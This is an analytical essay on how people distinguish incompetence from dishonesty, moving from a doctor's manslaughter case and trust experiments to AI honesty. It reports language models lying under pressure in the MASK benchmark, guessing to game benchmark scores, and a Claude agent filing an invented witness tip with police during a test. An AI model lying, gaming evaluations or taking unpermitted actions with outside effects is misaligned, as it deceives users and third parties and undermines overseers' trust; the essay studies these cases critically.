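People who looked at these facts reached very different conclusions. In 2012 prosecutors told her they would not charge her, but they changed their minds after an inquest. In 2015 a jury convicted her of manslaughter, after the judge told them that to do so they had to find her conduct "truly exceptionally bad". He gave her a two-year suspended sentence and said there was no evidence that she had neglected Jack out of laziness or selfishness. In 2017 a medical tribunal suspended her from practice for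 a year. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient, and in January 2018 two judges agreed and struck her off. In August the Court of Appeal restored the suspension.

The appeal judges thought the jury and the tribunal could both be right. The jury had to decide whether her own conduct that day had been exceptionally bad, and the judge had told jurors to set aside any feeling that the hospital was at fault. Both sides had agreed not to show them the hospital's report on its own failings. The tribunal's task was to protect the public in future, so it could give those failings more weight. The appeal judges noted that some cases of gross negligence are much worse than others, and that her sentence was conspicuously light.

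This settled what should happen to her career but not whether she should have had a criminal record. The argument for the conviction is that her failures were numerous and went on for hours, during which she had several chances to look again. But lack of ability hardly explains them, because her colleagues put her in the top third of trainees at her level. The tribunal found that she had been neither deliberate nor reckless. She could have asked the consultant for help, which is the closest thing to Gaius's muleteer leaving the mules at home. But she believed that Jack was improving, which is why she neither asked for help nor treated him properly.

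A hospital with a just culture would have asked her peers whether they could be sure of doing better on the same shift. Many doctors seem to have asked themselves that. In *Tragedy heaped upon tragedy*, Taylor and Reynolds describe doctors in uproar and a historic vote of no confidence in their regulator. The tribunal had found that she was no more likely than any other reasonably competent doctor to fall suddenly below the standard. This finding was meant to reassure her future patients, but it also implied that other competent doctors could fail as she had, and that a jury might call the failure manslaughter.

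## How people react to incompetence and to dishonesty

The jury that convicted Hadiza Bawa-Garba judged her conduct on a long and complicated day when a child, Jack, died. The verdict doesn't show how the jurors would have reacted to the same treatment if they had thought she lied about it or was indifferent to Jack's life. Psychologists can get closer to an answer by describing the same failure to different people and changing only the reason for it.

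### The incorrect tax return

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 students, most of them on graduate business courses, to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. Each student watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter tells the candidate, Ms Ballou, that people at her last firm say she filed a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version they say she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other that she did it on purpose.

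Ballou then either apologizes or denies it. When she apologizes, she accepts responsibility and promises that it won't happen again. When she denies it, she puts the story down to office politics. The four films were otherwise the same, and each student saw only one. The students then rated Ballou on scales from 1 to 7, with these average results:

| Accusation | Reply | Competence | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
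|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Students rated the candidate who admitted fraud as more competent than the one who admitted ignorance, but far lower in integrity. Foot had observed that saying "I did it deliberately" rebuts a charge of bad spelling but not a charge of injustice, and the students seem to have reasoned the same way about tax returns.

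Ballou did better to deny the accusation when she was accused of cheating and to apologize when she was accused of not knowing the rules. That apology made her seem more honest but hardly affected how competent she seemed. The students' answers about how much responsibility to give her showed a weaker version of the same pattern, and their general willingness to take a risk on her didn't clearly show it.

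In a second experiment, 444 students saw the same films and then read a ruling from the state accountancy board, which found Ballou either guilty or innocent. The same replies still tended to work best, but a reply hurt her if the ruling contradicted it. When she had denied being ignorant of the rules and the board found her guilty, her integrity rating was 2.62, almost the same as when she had confessed to fraud (2.63). When she had admitted her ignorance, it was 4.60. Bosk's surgeons similarly forgave technical errors but not concealment.

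Other reactions are harder to defend. When the board found Ballou guilty of fraud, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had confessed or falsely denied it, although they were much more willing to hire her if she had confessed. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalize false denials so little. Their experiments are good evidence of how people respond to a confession, but we can't tell from average ratings whether a confession *should* count in someone's favour.

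The results also give people a reason to present dishonesty as incompetence. Kurt Dirks, a co-author of the research, stresses in the Washington University in St. Louis news article *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that the tax return was the same in every version and that many real failures are ambiguous enough to be described either way. The article gives the example of Ken Lay, the former head of the energy company Enron, who answered fraud charges by saying that he hadn't known what his subordinates were doing.

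### Why one fraud may outweigh many honest returns

Kim and colleagues base their explanation on a theory by the psychologists Reeder and Brewer. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly but an unskilled person can't perform well, so they treat one success as good evidence of ability. They also assume that an honest person never cheats, while a dishonest person behaves honestly when it benefits them or when somebody is watching. People therefore treat one fraud as good evidence of bad character, but one honest act as poor evidence of good character. For example, they still see a baseball player who hits one home run as a home run hitter if he strikes out next time, and they still see someone who embezzles once as an embezzler after months of honest work.

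An example with invented numbers shows how this could be reasonable. Suppose a good hitter hits a home run in 1 of every 20 attempts and a poor one in 1 of every 1,000. A home run is then 50 times as likely to come from the good hitter's attempt as from the poor hitter's, so it is strong evidence of skill. A failure is only about 1.05 times as likely for the poor hitter, so it is weak evidence of a lack of skill. Similarly, suppose a dishonest bookkeeper steals in 1 month out of 20 and an honest one in 1 month out of 1,000. A theft is 50 times as likely in a month with the dishonest bookkeeper, so it is strong evidence of dishonesty, while a month without a theft is almost no evidence of honesty.

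But success is strong evidence of skill only when the task is hard. The novice archer hit the target 60% of the time, so a miss was stronger evidence about the archer's skill than a hit. Filing a correct return should be fairly easy for a senior tax accountant, so getting it wrong through ignorance should count heavily against her.

A pilot study suggests that the two accusations were about equally damaging, at least at first. Kim and colleagues had 71 other students rate Ballou just before and just after an accusation, without hearing her reply. The accusation of ignorance lowered her competence rating from 5.64 to 2.68, and the accusation of fraud lowered her integrity rating by almost exactly the same amount, from 5.11 to 2.14.

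In the main experiment, Ballou's competence rating recovered to 4.56 after she admitted ignorance, but her integrity rating was only 2.73 after she admitted fraud. She promised in both cases that it wouldn't happen again, and the difference may have more to do with whether an employer could believe that promise than with how much one success shows about ability. An employer can believe an honest person who promises to learn the tax rules, but a promise from someone who has just confessed to fraud depends on the honesty that is in doubt.

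Later studies complicate the advice about apologies. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that saying nothing works badly after either kind of failure, because it neither disputes the person's guilt nor promises improvement. *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) tested an organization's possible responses to its own ethical failure on 368 people. An apology had mixed effects, but in some respects it restored trust better than refusing responsibility did. People may find an organization's promise to change easier to believe than an individual's, because an organization can dismiss whoever was at fault. The evidence that people distinguish incompetence from dishonesty is therefore better than the evidence for any rule about when to apologize.

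All these ratings concern trust, and people can stop trusting someone without blaming them, as in Heil's comparison with taking away a driving licence. Ballou had also not harmed the students, so they had no personal reason for resentment.

### Clumsy robots and selfish robots

Experiments with robots often give participants something to lose. In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot*, Khavas, Perkins and colleagues (2021) designed a game in which a person and a robot search for hidden targets. Gold targets earn the team 100 points. In one version, the robot sometimes picks up red targets, which take 100 points from the team. In the other, it picks up pink targets, which also take 100 points from the team but add 100 to the robot's own score. After each round, the person decides whether to count the robot's points towards the team's total without seeing them first.

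The team loses the same amount in both versions, so the size of the loss can't be the reason if people reject the selfish robot's points more often. Khavas and colleagues planned to recruit 100 people online, but their paper describes only the design and has no results.

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a similar game played for real money. Each of the 44 participants was paired with either a human or a small humanoid robot. The participant lent the partner up to $13 a round. The partner then ran through a virtual maze collecting boxes that earned money, and decided how much to pay back. In the third and fourth rounds, the partner let the participant down by running into buildings and missing boxes, by mostly collecting boxes whose earnings it alone could keep, or by paying back less than it had promised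 for no apparent reason. Participants got back the same amount in all three cases.

Participants who saw the clumsy runner rated its ability lower. But the reason for the loss did not clearly affect how honest or well-meaning they thought the partner was, or how much they lent it afterwards. They rated humans and robots much alike, although after being let down they lent more to a robot than to a human.

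The runner who broke a promise didn't lose more goodwill than the one who ran into buildings, which suggests that people don't always care about the difference between incompetence and dishonesty. But the study had only 44 participants across six versions of the game, or about seven per version, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered. They add that a robot that kept money it had no use for may have confused participants. People aren't always lenient with robots, either. In *Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context*, Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues (2024) found that failures of ability reduced people's positive feelings more when the partner was a robot.

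### The guide who chose the quicker route

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, gave a robot a more believable motive. They sent 44 students on two simulated military missions with a guide that could detect explosives. Half the students followed a human soldier and half followed a four-legged robot. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, startling the student without harming them. After one explosion, the guide said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. After the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it admitted knowing that this had exposed the student to danger.

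Students rated the guide from 1 to 5 after the explosion and again after the explanation. When the guide mentioned the weak sensor, its ratings rose from 3.1 to 3.8 for benevolence (concern for the student's interests) and from 3.0 to 3.8 for integrity. When the guide said it had chosen speed, its benevolence rating fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7, and its integrity rating barely changed. Ability ratings improved after both explanations. Students responded similarly to the human and the robot.

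The students were equally frightened both times, but they cared whether the guide had been willing to put them at risk, as in Strawson's example of someone whose hand is trodden on. The guide that chose speed was trying to complete their shared mission, so it wasn't dishonest or selfish. People may therefore hold a choice against someone even when there was a respectable reason for it.

The comparison is flawed because only the guide with the weak sensor said "I failed", which made its explanation sound like an apology. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

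Students may have given the robot a low benevolence rating without thinking it bore them ill will. Kox and colleagues think a robot has no intentions of its own and that its choices reflect its developers' priorities. A student could agree and still give a low rating because the robot would probably put speed first again.

### Who people blame when an AI system hacks a bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants stories, most of them about an AI system that hacks bank accounts to make money. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 for how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

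In an experiment with 159 people, participants put more blame on whoever had chosen the crime, whether that was the user or the AI. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the average blame rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user only asked it to make money and the AI decided to do so by hacking, the average was 74 for the AI and 50 for the user. Ratings of causation shifted in the same direction. In a third version, the AI also set its own goal of getting money to gain influence over society, but its blame rating barely changed.

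Another experiment reversed the roles, with an AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking. Participants readily blamed AI systems, but they blamed humans more for the same act. A human who hacked accounts on an AI's orders received an average blame rating of 87, 40 points more than an AI that did so on a human's orders. A human who chose to hack after being asked only to make money averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see humans as freer to depart from instructions.

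Participants were less sensitive to choice when they judged the company that had developed the AI. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, and the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. In another, the developer never ran the tests. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both, even though ignoring a known danger seems worse than failing to look for one. The stories also differed in what the user had asked for, so this isn't a clean comparison of recklessness with negligence.

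The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description reduced the user's average blame from 50 to 28, even though nobody had told participants to share out a fixed amount of blame. Describing the AI in more detail can't make the user less guilty of the same act, so at least one of those averages must be a poor guide to how much blame the user deserved. Carro and Lagnado say that they are describing people's judgments, not recommending them.

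### Where the AI's share of the fault goes

A court can't find an AI system liable, because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign the fault they would otherwise have given the AI. They recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors, and each judged two of four stories about unintended harm involving generative AI. In one, an AI system deleted important business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then divided it again after learning that the AI couldn't bear any.

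Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data without checking with anyone first, a criticism one might make of a careless employee. But jurors who thought that the AI systems they used could plan or feel were at most slightly more likely to find the AI at fault. The jurors were also applying legal tests of fault, such as whether a party had taken reasonable care, and Mrs Weston failed that test without being morally to blame. So the 36% may not have felt anything like resentment towards the AI, which is a separate question from whether an AI system could deserve it.

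When the jurors could no longer assign any fault to the AI, they often shifted part of its share to the victim or the user. Suppose a juror had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the company is responsible for its AI as an employer is for an employee, its share should rise to 55% and the others should stay the same. By that standard, jurors shifted some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%) that had blamed the AI.

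A juror could also scale up everyone's share of the fault in proportion, giving the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%. Jurors gave the victim or the user more than these shares in only 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The choice between the two measures depends on whether companies should answer for everything their AI systems do, which the verdicts can't settle.

Three jurors started from those figures. One gave the AI's whole share to the company, and another raised the other parties' shares in proportion. The third gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. In a court that reduces damages by the victim's share of the fault, as Mr Nettleship's did, the third juror's change of mind would have cost the victim another 15% of the damages, even though the victim had done nothing new between the two verdicts.

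## When a language model says something false

In one of the stories the mock jurors judged, an AI system went wrong by deleting data. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own, also go wrong by saying false things. People then say the model was mistaken, lied or "hallucinated", and each word suggests a different fault.

Suppose a model drafts a speech containing a false statistic. The model may have learned the wrong figure in training. It may have the right figure but write a different one because the speaker would prefer it. Or it may have no settled figure and produce a plausible one. The false sentence can be the same in all three cases, just as Ms Ballou's tax return was the same whether she was ignorant or dishonest.

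### Separating accuracy from honesty

A model is accurate when what it believes or says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that AI developers had often presented scores on factual questions as evidence of honesty, so a model could seem more honest just by knowing more. Their benchmark, a fixed set of test items for comparing models, measures accuracy and honesty separately.

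Each of its 1,500 items concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). To find out what the model says without pressure, the researchers ask it directly three times, and on yes-or-no questions they also ask two related questions to check whether its answers are consistent. Separately, they give it a prompt that creates a reason to say something false, such as a request to help somebody who would benefit from the falsehood. Another language model records what each reply commits to. The researchers measure accuracy by comparing the answer without pressure to the facts, and honesty by comparing the answers with and without pressure.

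Suppose the prompt asks for a speech in which a governor boasts that poverty has almost disappeared. The first three rows below show what might happen. In the last row, the speech is for a charity director who wants poverty to sound common.

| Neutral answer | Answer in the speech | Accurate? | Honest? | Is the speech true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No | No |
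| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No | Yes |

The second and third speeches contain the same false sentence, but the second is a lie and the third is a mistake. Giving the third model the official figure could correct its mistake, but the second model already has the figure, so its lie would need a different correction.

In the fourth row, the model contradicts its own neutral answer and happens to be right. On a yes-or-no question, contradicting a false belief always produces a true statement. Ren and colleagues would still count that statement as a lie, since they define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get somebody to accept it.

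### How honest the models were

Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models. Four of their results show why the scores need some care. (Llama 3.2 1B is a very small model. In the remaining cases, a model avoided the question or had no consistent view.)

| Model | Lied | Explicitly honest | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
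| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

The benchmark's main honesty score is the percentage of items on which a model did not lie. The tiny Llama model scores 86.9%, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73.4%. But Llama neither lied nor gave an honest answer on 73% of the items, and a model can't contradict its own view if it doesn't have a consistent one. Among items on which a model either lied or was explicitly honest, Claude was honest 64% of the time, Llama 51%, GPT-4o 33% and Grok 18%.

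Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to have lower honesty scores (−0.60). Small models' lack of consistent views explains part of the negative correlation, which weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers left out the items on which models had no consistent view. More training had improved the models' knowledge of the answers but hadn't made them more likely to give the answers they knew.

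Many newer models do far better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished items, the highest honesty scores are about 96%, though several models score below 50%. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores of about 45% for the model it covers and most of the comparison models, but 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These scores exclude items where the testers couldn't identify what the model knew, so they aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of tests by the AI company Anthropic, lists 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

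Progress has not been steady, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that it lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, though less often than the other models in the comparison. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often went along with instructions to assert something it knew to be false if it judged that the falsehood would do little harm. (Plenty of people do the same when a host asks about the soup.)

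*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's results, describes a similar split. Most of the seven newer models fitted the old pattern, in which more computing power went with less honesty. Two were among the most accurate and also much more honest than that pattern would predict. So models don't necessarily become less honest as they know more.

Some lies may also have a defence. Researchers at Anthropic used a test in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user would misuse the right ones. This is a little like the parent who falsely praises the villain's sweater to save a child, except that the parent had no safe alternative, while the model could have refused to answer.

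### Whether a neutral answer shows a belief

MASK depends on treating a model's answer as a belief when the model isn't under pressure to lie and its answers to related questions agree. Ren and colleagues accept that it is disputed whether language models believe anything in the human sense. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France will answer "Paris" when asked, and will give directions to Paris when a driver asks the way to the capital. Models often show the same consistency, and larger models passed the consistency checks more often than small ones.

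MASK needs evidence of what information a model has, and it gets this in much the same way that people judge one another's beliefs, by checking whether what somebody says fits with the rest of what they say and do. One could object that this shows only a stable disposition to produce certain words. Kripke had a similar worry about the plus sign, since a disposition settles what a person *will* say and not what would be right. But that worry is about what makes an answer right, which MASK doesn't need to explain.

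A harder problem is that the neutral question is also a prompt. The researchers tell the model that it is a helpful assistant and then ask about poverty. In the other setting, they may tell it that it works for the governor. The model is following instructions both times, so it isn't obvious why the first reply should count as sincere and the second as a performance.

Ren and colleagues followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to take it out of its role, asking in effect whether what it had just said was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies, so the benchmark probably isn't mislabelling most answers. But this doesn't settle which role is sincere, because a model that has gone back to being a helpful assistant would compare what it said in the role with its neutral answer and report the difference whichever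 role was sincere.

It is also unclear whom the model is deceiving. In some items it misleads the user directly, for example by denying a fact given privately in its instructions. In others it writes something for the user to give to other people. A human speechwriter who puts a false figure in a speech at the governor's request hasn't lied to the governor. The voters might call the speechwriter an accomplice, but would probably direct most of their anger at the governor. The researchers wrote situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, and treated that as enough without checking each reply for an intention to deceive.

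The benchmark therefore gives fairly good evidence that many false answers don't come from a lack of information, which we need to know to tell a lie from an ordinary mistake. It gives much weaker evidence that a person could reasonably resent whatever produced those answers.

### Why a model guesses

Some false answers don't fit any row of the table. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. Under MASK's rules the model would have no belief about the date, so it would be neither lying nor reporting a mistaken belief.

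Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a language model states with confidence. Kalai and colleagues think these errors aren't mysterious, and attribute them partly to each of the two main stages of training.

In the first stage, *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Any model can be turned into a judge for the easier task, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

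error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The share misjudged is measured on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The middle term is tiny for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the cut-off, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is normally small after pretraining. So if the model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, nearly 20% of the birthdays it produces will be wrong.

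A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can only know the birthday if it has seen it in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues would expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already argued that models which predict text well should make such errors even under ideal conditions. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text very poorly.

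That explains why a model lacks the right date but not why it doesn't admit this. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers refine the model and judge their success largely by benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer with small fabrications.

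If two models take a test of 100 questions that gives a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing can raise a model's score. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a 1 in 4 chance of guessing each of the others. The model that leaves the other 40 blank scores 60, while the model that guesses scores 70 on average. Developers who want a high place on the leaderboard will prefer the model that guesses, even though it gives an average of 30 false answers and the other gives none.

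Kalai and colleagues propose stating in the question how confident the model should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% sure of its answer can then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. At exactly 75%, both choices have the same expected score. On the test of 100 questions, the cautious model would still score 60, but the guesser could expect 60 + 10 − 90 = −20.

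The choice of threshold can change which model looks better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on questions it had to answer from memory, and reports that its accuracy was 11% higher than Claude Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If both figures are shares of all the questions, the newer model left fewer blank and gave 11 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Anthropic's score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so the newer model came out 5 points ahead. A threshold of 0.75 would subtract three points for each wrong answer and put it 7 points behind.

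This makes false answers look much more like wrong notes than like lies. But guessing in an exam is harmless only because everyone knows that candidates guess. Somebody who asks a doctor for the right dose of a medicine doesn't expect a blind guess, stated confidently. Kalai and colleagues suggest that life outside school teaches people when to admit uncertainty, whereas developers keep models in exam conditions. If they are right, a model that makes up a dose is doing what its training rewarded, in a setting where that behaviour is dangerous. On Amaya's account, Oscar Grant's death had a similar cause, because the officer's training with the gun made him draw it.

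The scoring rule doesn't remove errors of belief, because a model that is 90% sure of something false will answer under any threshold below 0.9. The rule also wouldn't do much about the governor's speech, where the model has the right figure and a reason to write a different one.

### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater take a third view in *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024). They borrow the term from Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, while a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. A salesman who praises a car he has never looked at is bullshitting even if the car is good.

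Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that the model tried to perceive the world and misperceived it. On their view, the model produces text that resembles what a person might write, in the same way whether the result is true or false, without trying to represent the world at all. They call this "soft" bullshit, which, unlike "hard" bullshit, involves no attempt to mislead anybody about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind but more tentative about the hard kind, which depends on whether it can have something like intentions.

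This description fits the three birthdays very well but the poverty figures less well. Simple indifference to the truth would not easily explain why a model's neutral answers are mostly right and consistent, or why they change when a customer would like a different answer. Developers also reward correct answers during post-training, so what a model writes depends at least partly on what is true.

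Kalai and colleagues also mention research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions, and found cases in which Claude Opus 5 made up facts while internally representing them as fabrications. The tool may mistranslate, and the researchers mostly studied an early version of the model in conversations that other checks had already flagged, so we can't tell how common this is. But if the descriptions are right, some of what people call hallucination is closer to lying than either Kalai or Hicks suggests.

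A defender of the indifference view could reply that registering the truth isn't the same as caring about it. Frankfurt's salesman may know that the car has a bad gearbox and still not care whether what he says about it is true. Jenny, the chess player in Horst's example, found the right moves only as long as Magnus was watching, and a model may likewise produce true answers only as long as its training has rewarded them. This reply seems fair, but it makes the charge of indifference less serious, because a thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and that isn't a fault if its readings are accurate.

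The charge of indifference sounds serious because we blame people for being indifferent. We blame a car salesman who doesn't care whether he sells a bad car, because he could have inspected the car and the buyer was entitled to expect that he had. To blame a model in this way, we would have to think that it could have cared about the user and didn't, which Hicks, Humphries and Slater don't need to claim. Their argument works better as a warning to people who treat a model's output as testimony, since they may have a duty to check it.

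### The lawyers who stood by six invented cases

Roberto Mata sued Avianca over an injury on a flight. His lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which had a volume and page number. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers $5,000.

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mata's lawyers were sanctioned for continuing to vouch for the cases in their brief after Avianca's lawyers and the judge had questioned whether those cases existed, not for using ChatGPT. Filing the brief was mainly a failure of competence and diligence. The lawyers breached their duty of candour to the court when they kept relying on the cases despite having strong reason to think they were false. The surgeons Bosk studied made nearly the same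 distinction between cutting a bile duct and hiding the injury.

Restrepo and colleagues go further and claim that in every documented instance the AI's error led to a deeper ethical failure by a human. Their own examples don't support this. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer cited three non-existent cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had found with Google's chatbot. The judge criticised the lawyer but imposed no sanctions because there was no proof of bad faith.

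Many of the lawyers in the early cases said they hadn't known that a chatbot could make things up. Not knowing this was reasonable in late 2022, but it is much less reasonable now that several American bar associations have told lawyers to learn what these tools get wrong. Restrepo and colleagues try to weaken the excuse further with a mathematical model in which a chatbot drafts several correct passages and then, at a calculable point, switches to an invented case. They chose the numbers that represent "correct" and "false" content themselves, for a drastically simplified system, so the model doesn't show when a real chatbot will fail. But they make a good practical point that a lawyer who finds the first few citations correct may stop checking too soon.

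In *Coomer v. Lindell* (2025), a federal judge in Colorado identified nearly thirty defective citations in one brief and fined two lawyers $3,000 each. Neither that court nor the Fifth Circuit, in *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), needed the mathematics or had to decide whether the software had lied, guessed or bullshitted. Restrepo and colleagues cite both decisions as evidence that lawyers' existing duties are enough to justify sanctions.

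The High Court in London reached much the same position in June 2025, when it considered two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 authorities a solicitor relied on did not exist. His client had done the research, using AI tools among other things, and the solicitor had not checked it. The client apologized and took responsibility, but this did not excuse the solicitor, because the duty to check was his. The judges warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

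### Who answers for a chatbot

The lawyers had a duty because they signed the documents, and a company can have one because it offers customers a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

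Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia tribunal that heard the claim found this remarkable, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on the other page, but the tribunal saw no reason he should have known which part of the website to trust. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

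The airline was much like the Roman master who hired out a slave as a mule driver and had to answer for having chosen him. Nobody suggested that Air Canada had meant to deceive Moffatt, or that anyone there knew what the chatbot had told him. As in Mrs Weston's case, the test was whether the airline's conduct met an objective standard of care. If the chatbot had given the same answer during testing, before any customer could use it, the answer would have been just as inaccurate, but the airline would have owed nobody anything.

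A false statement doesn't always mean that somebody has breached a duty. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) a judge in Georgia ruled for the company without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the accusation was false, and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any harm.

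ChatGPT's statement about Walters was far more serious than the Air Canada chatbot's statement about fares. But Moffatt had good reason to rely on what a company told him about its own prices, whereas the journalist had the lawsuit in front of him and had reason to doubt ChatGPT's summary. OpenAI's position might have been weaker if Walters had complained and ChatGPT had kept telling people that he was an embezzler. The answers would have been just as false as before, but the company would have known about them and could have tried to stop them.

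## When an AI agent works around a restriction

At 11.27 on the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Posing as a witness, it described an invented sighting of "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, and asked the police to get in touch. ChatGPT's false accusation against Mark Walters reached only the journalist who had asked about the lawsuit. Claude, however, was working as an AI agent, which could take actions such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, so its false statement went directly to the people it could mislead.

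The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives Anthropic's explanation. During a test, Claude had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, the law professor Anat Lior adds that the page didn't even describe a suspect. She argues that the model treated anything not on the list of forbidden actions as acceptable. A human worker with the same list would have known not to send the police an invented eyewitness account, and the lack of a rule about forms would hardly have been an excuse.

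Anthropic says its records indicate that Claude wrote the tip as sample content for a practice task and not to mislead the police. Claude also asked the police to contact the writer but left the boxes for a name and contact details blank, which would be odd in a serious attempt to fool a detective. The blank boxes are weak evidence, though, because the ban on entering personal data could also explain them.

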